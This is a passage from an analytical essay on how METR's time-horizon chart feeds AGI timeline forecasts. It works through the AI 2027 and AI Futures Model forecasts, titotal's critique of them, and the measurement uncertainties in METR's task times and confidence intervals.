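Newman accepted that month-long programming would make AGI more plausible, but thought the time needed to reach it had to be added to the time from there to AGI. If the horizon doubled every three and a half months, in the middle of a range Thomas Kwa had suggested, one-month tasks were about two years off. If AGI took another two years, it would arrive in 2029, still later than the boldest forecasts. The first estimate has held up well, since the measurements of November 2026 also point to a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027. The second, for the step from programming to everything else, is still a guess, and it can't be derived from the time-horizon data.

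The most informative reply came from a forecaster who had built his own timelines model. He wrote that how far the study should move people depended on what they had believed before. He thought Kokotajlo, who had given AGI a 50% chance by 2027, was right to lower that estimate a little. His own estimate was 20 to 25%, and he left it about the same. He thought that anyone at 10% or below should probably go up. Another commenter had moved toward shorter timelines after seeing preliminary results that showed only the fast recent growth, then moved most of the way back when the longer trend came out.

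Kokotajlo considered the chart the most important evidence available, but he took it as a reason to expect AGI slightly later. In this group, the chart narrowed the range of opinion rather than pushing everyone toward earlier dates. But this evidence comes from a few people who were already absorbed in forecasting and chose to explain their reasons publicly, so it doesn't show what share of safety researchers rely on the chart, or how much.

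### From comments to forecasts

By the summer of 2025, people were also using new points on the chart to check earlier forecasts. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The steepest curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year. *tdko's Shortform* took the nearly tenfold gap as strong evidence against that curve.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is an example of plain extrapolation. It forecast that horizons on METR's suite, or on similar tasks, would double about every 170 days for the next two years, so that the 50% horizon would reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or about five doublings from GPT-5's two and a quarter hours, and five doublings at that pace take a little under two and a half years. The post said that slightly faster growth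 was plausible, and that the horizon would stop meaning much once the 80% figure passed one month. In September 2026, more than a year before the forecast date, GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's newer tasks was about one work week, one doubling short of two weeks.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a median estimate of three years until AGI, based on the faster growth in time horizons that METR reported in January 2026. But the post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies already spend a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress.

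In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI Futures Model*, a new version of its model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. METR's chart contains no such estimate, so a forecaster can move a date by several years without changing the trend. Kwa then made a simplified version of the model with only eight parameters, which METR published in February 2026. According to METR, it predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

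Some LessWrong members thought the data could not support all this. *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, objects to large inferences from what its author counted as just 14 samples. In the nine months since the chart came out, people had used it for many purposes besides the one METR intended. The post's examples include inferences about AGI timelines, the race between the United States and China, the gap between open and closed models, research priorities and the quality of individual models.

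### Beyond the forums

In early 2026, even the chart's critics took its influence for granted. In *Against the METR graph*, published that January, Witkin argued that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR had timed too few people, mostly from its own network. He also wrote that researchers, engineers and business people kept posting screenshots of the chart on X, and that publications covering AI cited it regularly, including *Transformer*, where his essay appeared. He noted that the AI Futures Project had recently called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

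Witkin also quoted Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wrote in his letter on the year 2025 that the benchmark was "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". This is one engineer's impression. But people who first meet the subject through the chart have little to compare it with, whereas Kokotajlo had thought about timelines for years and fitted the chart into views he already held.

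In January 2026, David Rein, who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper, appeared on the podcast AXRP (*47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). The host, Daniel Filan, introduced the paper as probably Rein's best-known work in the community concerned with existential risk from AI. The same month, METR published a list of common misreadings of the time horizon, including the idea that it measures how long an AI can work on its own.

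In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, from February 2026, Jacob Steinhardt, who works on AI evaluation at the organization Transluce, compared METR's time horizons to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That record became a foundation of climate policy because it let governments follow the problem as it grew. Steinhardt thought time horizons could similarly track what AI can do and help governments decide at what level of capability rules should take effect. He argued that agents that can do week-long tasks unsupervised pose very different problems from agents limited to a few minutes.

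He admitted that carbon dioxide was the obvious thing to measure because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming, and that the right quantity for AI is less clear. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen add that the Keeling Curve records a physical quantity, while a time horizon is an estimate that depends on the statistical model used to calculate it. This weakens the comparison if a government wants to write a threshold of, say, 40 hours into law, but it matters less if the chart is only used to warn that capabilities are growing quickly. Fox recommended the latter use in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer with advice for policymakers. Fox wrote that it did not matter much whether the leading model's true horizon was 12 hours or 16, and that policymakers should watch the slope.

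The general press followed in the spring. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, wrote that METR's chart dominated discussion among people who consider AI the most important technology of their lifetime, and that a metric loses precision as it becomes a meme. In April, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* visited METR's office for *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), which *The Indian Express* also carried. Roose called the chart a "discourse-dominating obsession" among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and people who follow the industry, and likened it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told him that the evaluations had "escaped containment" and reached people far outside Silicon Valley's AI community.

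Roose found that optimists used the trend line to argue that AGI was close, while people worried about safety used the same line as evidence of approaching catastrophe. He pointed out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely it is to take over. But he described METR's question as how long agents could work before getting stuck, which is close to the mistake on METR's January list. He also wrote that agents completed tasks of the measured length "reliably", though the main figure is for tasks at which they fail half the time. Both descriptions make the systems sound more capable than METR had claimed.

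METR's researchers had the same data and caveats but differed about how worried to be. When Roose asked them how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, would begin during 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. METR's president, Chris Painter, said it was the first year in which fully automating AI research within the year felt possible. Some of METR's staff were more alarmed than those numbers suggest. After one release of the chart, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a METR researcher told old college friends, in a note he also posted online, that the future was going to be "totally insane and chaotic".

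Roose also reported that AI companies tried to outdo one another's time horizons and had spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of keeping the line going up. The spending is weak evidence of the chart's influence, since the companies wanted better models for commercial reasons anyway. But people in the safety community have also worried that the chart might speed up the progress it measures. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, written by a contributor of one of the tasks in METR's suite, criticizes the chart by comparing it to Moore's law. Chip companies came to treat the rate that law predicted as the pace they had to match or fall behind, and the author thought that time horizons likewise both predict and cause progress in AI. The author also thought, without being certain, that such work increases the risk of catastrophe on balance. On this view, safety researchers who share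 the chart as a warning may be adding to that risk.

In May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, so anyone extrapolating from then on had to start from a minimum or from an older model. Anthropic still extrapolated in *When AI builds itself*, published in June. It used a doubling time of about four months and suggested that, if the trend held, AI might in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. This projection follows from the trend, since three doublings in a year from 16 hours in March 2026 give 128 hours, or a little over three work weeks. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in such projections, but this one was no bolder than those that safety researchers had been making for a year.

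By that summer, slowing down AI development had become front-page news in the United States. Fithian and Nguyen write that the chart had already helped start the campaign for a slowdown, and they name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders among its advocates. They cite no statement by either, so it is uncertain how much the chart influenced the two men's position.

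## How do forecasters turn the trend into a date?

To get a date from METR's chart, a forecaster has to choose three numbers: the time horizon of the best current model, the horizon an AI would need for the job in question, and the doubling time. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two horizons is the number of doublings still to come, so the calculation is

arrival = start + D × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

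where D is the doubling time and the start is the current model's release date.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026. A work month of 167 hours is almost 14 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. AI would reach that horizon in about May 2027 at four months per doubling, or in the spring of 2028 at seven. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, which puts it in mid-2028 at the faster pace and mid-2030 at the slower one. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, and using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, puts the work year in the spring of 2028, slightly earlier than the mid-2028 estimate.

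### Which inputs move the date

Many forecasters require a success rate above 50%, and many think METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work is. Either view leads them to start from a shorter current horizon. The table below starts from Opus 4.6, with its 80% horizon assumed to be a quarter of its 50% horizon, the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| What the forecaster requires | Doublings from February 2026 | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
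|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 3.8 | May 2027 | spring 2028 |
| Work year, 50% success | 7.4 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Work year, 80% success | 9.4 | spring 2029 | summer 2031 |
| Work year, 50% success, tenfold gap to real work | 10.7 | late summer 2029 | spring 2032 |
| Work year, 80% success, tenfold gap to real work | 12.7 | spring 2030 | summer 2033 |

These dates span six years, although every row starts from the same model and assumes steady exponential growth.

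The doubling time matters more for more distant targets, because it applies to every doubling needed to reach them. Increasing it from four months to seven adds less than a year to the first row and more than three years to the last. The other inputs each add a fixed number of doublings, so they add less time when the doubling time is short.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by two doublings. Requiring 98% would delay it by five or six, or almost two years at the faster pace, but this assumes that the success curve keeps the same shape, which is only a guess. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, the suite would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, nearly all of them free of errors.

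A tenfold gap between the benchmark and real work delays the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster pace of four months per doubling and 23 at the slower one. The gap for AI companies' own work may be smaller. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at a half or a third of the METR figure, which would delay the date by four to six months at the faster pace.

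However, subtracting a fixed number of doublings makes sense only if the gap between the benchmark and real work stays the same size. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data on its own use of AI that the gap is widening. If he is right, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on the benchmark. If it doubled every eight months rather than every four, it would reach one work year in early 2031 instead of mid-2028, a much longer delay than a constant tenfold gap would cause.

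The required horizon is the hardest input to justify. Choosing a work year over a work month adds 3.6 doublings, and no measurement shows which one a given job requires. Kwa also doubts that very long horizons have a definite meaning. When he wrote, in early 2026, the tasks in METR's suite were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can carry out a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job unaided. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so in Kwa's view the question had no right answer. Forecasters often set the required horizon very high to make up for everything the benchmark leaves out, so the number has little to do with how long any task in the job takes.

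### The forecast published with *AI 2027*

The timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 extended the trend to the time horizon its forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. It defined a superhuman coder as an AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Nikola Jurkovic thought an 80% horizon of a month and a half would be enough. Eli Lifland required ten years, because he wanted to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks.

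The forecasters used two methods, and the simpler one extended METR's trend. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. Each forecaster gave roughly a 40% probability to steady doubling and about as much to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then added a few months for the superhuman coder to become cheap, and shortened the total because AI would increasingly help with AI research. A simulation repeated this calculation many times with random values from the forecasters' ranges, which produced a spread of dates.

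The 10% reduction has a large effect. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months in all. Counting 2,000 working hours to the year, the two required horizons come out as follows, before any help from AI.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
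| Lifland: 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland's estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need differed by a factor of 80. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, that difference shifts the forecast date by 28 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, as on a superexponential curve, it shifts the date by less than eight months, so the required horizon matters little to a forecaster who accepts that curve.

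The second method, which the forecasters preferred, began with RE-Bench, the machine-learning research problems in METR's suite. They estimated when AI would match the best human on it, then used horizon growth to estimate when AI could do clearly specified programming tasks about a month long. To this they added their own guesses for the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as the gap between working on modest programs and working on very large ones. On their central guesses, horizon growth would take about 18 months and closing the gaps another two years.

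FutureSearch (2025) later wrote that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Counted from April 2025, its average date is 2.7 times as far off as Jurkovic's median, but less than twice as far off as Lifland's.

### titotal's critique and the authors' corrections

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under the name titotal examined the forecast's code and published a long critique. He mainly criticized the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond and the required horizon is a trillion years. A Reddit user ran the actual simulation with the starting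 horizon cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035.

titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted a reason to believe in this one. The authors had not explained why they chose 10%, and the simulation treated that number as certain, along with the 15-minute starting horizon.

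The forecasters' adjustment for AI speeding up research also had problems. They applied it to every curve, so the growth they described as exponential was faster than exponential. titotal also ran the formula backward and found that it put progress at about 0.6 times the 2024 pace in 2022 and 1.1 times that pace at the start of the simulation. But Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. With the speedup included, the typical superexponential curve didn't match METR's historical data.

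For the second method, the authors described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code took the date of saturation directly from each forecaster. titotal first called the description a falsehood, then apologized after finding the forecasters' dates in a table in the write-up, but maintained that the description misled readers. A graph on the *AI 2027* website, which the authors and their allies had shared widely, did not come from the model. Its caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling, while the model used 10%, and it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, while the correct 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

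titotal's last argument applies to anyone who extrapolates the chart. METR had 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than an exponential, and the fits were almost equally good. By 2030 one of them implied an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and he accepted several of its points while disagreeing about method and philosophy. He agreed that the graph did not represent the simulations, and he agreed to withdraw the argument that growth is superexponential because companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. Lifland's revised model treated the 10% as uncertain and gave dates about two years later, with a median of 2030 under the preferred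 method. It also included a chance of about 90% that superexponential growth would begin eventually, often only after the horizon had passed some threshold. titotal thought this part was worse than before and could see no reason for growth to wait for a threshold.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the first model's output for Lifland was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes he had not yet found. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

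The critique seriously weakens the 2025 model, but it doesn't show that superhuman coders are far away. titotal drew six curves, each with supporting arguments, which reach the required horizons anywhere from within a year to never. Most reach them within ten years. One continues the fast doubling of 2024 and 2025, reaching Jurkovic's requirement in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029. The horizons METR has measured since then have grown at about that pace. A forecaster could have predicted them using a plain exponential with a short doubling time, without the disputed curve.

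### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues define as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than do without it.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with software improvements that get more out of it. In the original version, the forecasters used METR's data to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. They related past time horizons to effective compute, extended that relation to the horizon they thought necessary, and then simulated when a company would have enough. The date therefore depends on investment in chips and on how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as on METR's trend. If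 spending on data centers slows, the model forecasts slower progress, whereas the simple formula still projects the same growth rate.

One setting determines how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. If its value is 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. Below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and above 1, each is harder. For example, if effective compute grows steadily, the first doubling takes four months, and AI needs ten doublings, then the ten take 40 months in total with a value of 1, 26 months with 0.9, and 64 months with 1.1.

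The effect is even larger in the full model. Kwa says that this setting alone can move the arrival of the automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data from which to estimate it. When one Effective Altruism Forum user set it to 1, the predicted arrival was 2042. Much of the case for a lower value is that a sufficiently capable AI could do tasks of any length, so horizons must eventually rise steeply. Kwa finds this a good argument, but it doesn't determine what the value should be.

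The new model thus kept the difficulty titotal had found in the old one, but the difficulty is now visible because visitors to the project's website can change the setting and see how the date moves.

At publication, the model's headline dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on the model, set their own inputs and adjusted the results by judgment, so their personal medians differed from the headline dates. Kokotajlo's was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

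### How the authors' dates have moved

Over the next eleven months the authors updated their forecasts three times, and almost every change was toward earlier dates.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
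| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

METR's trend accounted for much of the change in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted the TH1.1 suite and added new models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, saying he did so because Opus 4.6 was impressive.

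The simple formula shows roughly how much these two changes matter. Assuming an 80% horizon of three hours in February 2026, it gives a date of early 2031 for a required horizon of three years and a doubling time of 5.5 months. With a required horizon of one year and a doubling time of four months, the date is spring 2029. The faster doubling time accounts for about 16 months of the difference, and the lower requirement for about six. Kokotajlo's published dates are earlier because his version of the model adds superexponential growth and AI's help with research.

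His reason for lowering the requirement deserves some suspicion. Opus 4.6 shortened the forecast twice, first by raising the trend and then by lowering the requirement. The second change is legitimate if the model proved more useful than its horizon had suggested, since a shorter horizon might then be enough to replace programmers. But he cut the requirement by two-thirds based only on his own impression of one model.

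The forecasters also had evidence from outside the benchmark. Annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers they respected at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than they did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

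In April the AI Futures Project still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. By August it was looking for something better. It listed two "huge weaknesses" of the time horizon: nobody knows which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree widely about how superexponential the trend should be. It added two alternatives, extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue or extrapolating coding uplift, and preferred coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

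Their simple version of the uplift method repeats the earlier calculation, but the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

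This method has a clearer target than the time-horizon method but a less certain starting point. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of 4 times, which may well be an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting speedup of 1.2 times moves the date to the spring of 2029, and one of 4 times moves it to September 2027. Lifland and colleagues concede that the time horizon is easier to measure.

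Each author weighted the three methods and then adjusted the result. Kokotajlo was struck that his inputs gave almost the same date by all three, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than he thought, because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and the authors say they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming what they already believed. Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts later than the model's, partly to allow for unknown errors. They also thought long delays were much more likely than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

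Forecasts before the August update did not make clear whether they allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Since that update, the authors have forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the apparent shift in the dates since 2025 may reflect this change of definition.

### The November update

The largest revision came less than three months later. On 5 November METR published a report, separate from its time-horizon work, on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.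 Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%.

They now focused on the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave AI that could automate all white-collar work a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

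Several calculations supported these dates. Some used research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and one used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that employees report | mid-2028 |
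| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

None of the first four methods uses METR's time-horizon trend. The forecasters had treated that trend as their best single piece of evidence, but within seven months they announced their shortest timelines since *AI 2027*, based mainly on other evidence.

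The new evidence is weaker than the change in dates suggests. The forecasters got the February date by discarding nearly all of their model's runs and relying on the few left. When they also required those runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate may also be too high, and a value near the bottom of its range would have surprised them much less. In August they judged that AI's contribution to research was well behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but in November they judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of it. Some of that reversal may reflect real progress, but it also shows how uncertain these estimates are.

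Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher dropped from about 2030 to 2027 in one step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of reaching this milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier.

Outsiders have little way to judge whether so large a step was justified. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report because it might help competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. titotal could criticize the 2025 forecast in detail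 because its code and METR's data were public. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can scrutinize the measurements behind the November dates in the same way.

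## How precise are the time-horizon estimates?

METR has measured the doubling time far more precisely than the horizon of any one model, because an error that overstates every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length tilts the line, because it distorts the horizons of recent models, which are hours long, more than those of early models, which were seconds or minutes long.

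For example, suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but for longer tasks the true time in minutes is the recorded time raised to the power 0.9. Then

log₂(true horizon) = 0.9 × log₂(recorded horizon)

and each doubling of the recorded horizon is only nine-tenths of a doubling of the true one. If recorded horizons double every four months, true horizons double every 4/0.9 = 4.4 months.

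| Recorded horizon | True horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 40 hours | 18 hours |
| 167 hours (one work month) | 66 hours |

The correction changes the doubling time by only about a tenth, but it shortens the longest horizons by more than half. A forecaster who starts from a recorded horizon of 40 hours and a four-month doubling time would expect a one-month horizon in about eight months. With the corrected figures, the forecast is about fourteen months, mostly because the starting horizon is shorter.

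### Few tasks at the frontier

METR's published intervals cover one source of error, chance in which tasks ended up in the suite. METR calculates each interval by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from its tasks, in which some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the success curve. It repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

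Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 METR note that readers should take these ranges literally. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals for earlier models ran from about half the central estimate to about double it. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that is more than a year of progress.

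The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks of the right length. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some longer ones that it usually fails. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the original suite, and the leading models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. Each task in that range accounts for seven percentage points of the success rate there.

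Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. As Lee explains, this left too few failures to put an upper limit on what the model could do, so the top of its interval is much further from the central value than the bottom is. David Rein of METR said at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because the models attempt largely the same tasks. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

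The intervals also treat the human time for every task as exactly known. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite of 228 tasks, 29% have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Fithian and Nguyen. METR therefore estimated the times of more than four-fifths of the longest tasks but only about a fifth of the rest. Any consistent bias in the estimates would grow with task length and so change the slope.

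Kwa argues that errors in the recorded task times would have little effect on the trend. The longest tasks in the suite are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of about 13 doublings. If the recorded times were correct for the shortest tasks and gradually rose to twice the true time for the longest, the trend would be too steep by about one doubling in 13, or 8%.

This is a good defense of the trend since 2019, but a poor one of the recent acceleration. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that errors in the long tasks could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 horizon doubled every 3.7 months. If METR had overestimated the times of the longer tasks by a factor of two, Opus 4.5's horizon might be about 160 minutes instead of 320, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would hardly change. The doubling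 time over those nine months would then be 6.4 months, and most of the acceleration would disappear. If METR had underestimated those times instead, the acceleration would be sharper.

METR's choice of tasks could also bias the slope of the trend. Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but some selection bias may remain. If the long tasks are harder for AI than ordinary work of the same length, the horizon estimates for recent models are too low.

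TH2 fixed the most pressing problem, a lack of tasks that the best models would fail, but it still relies on estimates of how long tasks take humans. Newsroom America describes the tasks METR added as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. METR probably uses estimates partly because timing people on long tasks is expensive. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid the people it timed on HCAST, one attempt at a 100-hour task would cost $5,000 to $10,000 before any bonus, and the attempt might fail.

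### The people METR timed

Even where METR has measured how long tasks take people, the measurements come from few people. METR recruited 140 people to attempt HCAST tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. They made 563 attempts, of which the original time-horizon study used 286 successful ones on 97 tasks, or about three per task. In January 2026, Witkin made this his main criticism of the chart, calling it "unscientific in the extreme" to draw conclusions about software engineers in general from about three people per task, all from one social network.

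Timing only three people per task produces mostly random error, which has a limited effect on the horizon estimates. If one person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of two, the geometric mean of three people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, or six-tenths of a doubling. That is a serious error for a single task, but it is small compared with the 13 doublings between the shortest and longest tasks, and errors on different tasks partly cancel. According to Kwa, the results hardly changed when METR added random noise to the human times. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

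Recruiting through one network is a bigger problem, because it could make all the times too short or all of them too long. If METR's contacts are faster than the typical engineer, METR has understated how long the tasks take, and the horizons are too short by the typical engineer's standard. They are still too long by the standard of engineers at the leading AI companies, who Kwa thinks would be even faster. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at four months per doubling.

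Witkin also objected that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But METR also offered bonuses for completing tasks and for speed. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone had spent on it, and the fastest person received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour could earn $80 by taking an extra hour, or $320 by finishing first. People with no hope of finishing first still had a reason to go slowly, so some of the recorded times may be too long, which would make the horizons too long as well.

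Two of METR's other choices have the opposite effect, shortening the horizons and making AI look less capable. First, METR left out failed attempts when it estimated how long tasks take people because, Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The alternative is to treat someone who gives up after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Second, METR averaged the successful times with the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would have made them about 25% longer. If the two effects multiply, the horizons could be 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as METR reported, which is still less than one doubling.

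Witkin's point about leaked answers is harder to dismiss. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin tried to find out how many of these were in the time-horizon study, and could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks it used. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that remembers an answer can pass without being able to do the work, so some estimated horizons may be too long.

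Memorization would make the doubling time wrong only if it had helped some generations of models more than others. That is possible, since a solution published in 2023 could be in the training data of a 2025 model but not of GPT-2. Witkin's count doesn't measure the size of this effect, and he concedes that this is a minor problem compared with the human times.

His remaining objection, that METR's tasks are unrealistic, is mainly about whether the trend holds for other work, because METR can measure how long a task takes even if the task is artificial.

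### How human time relates to difficulty

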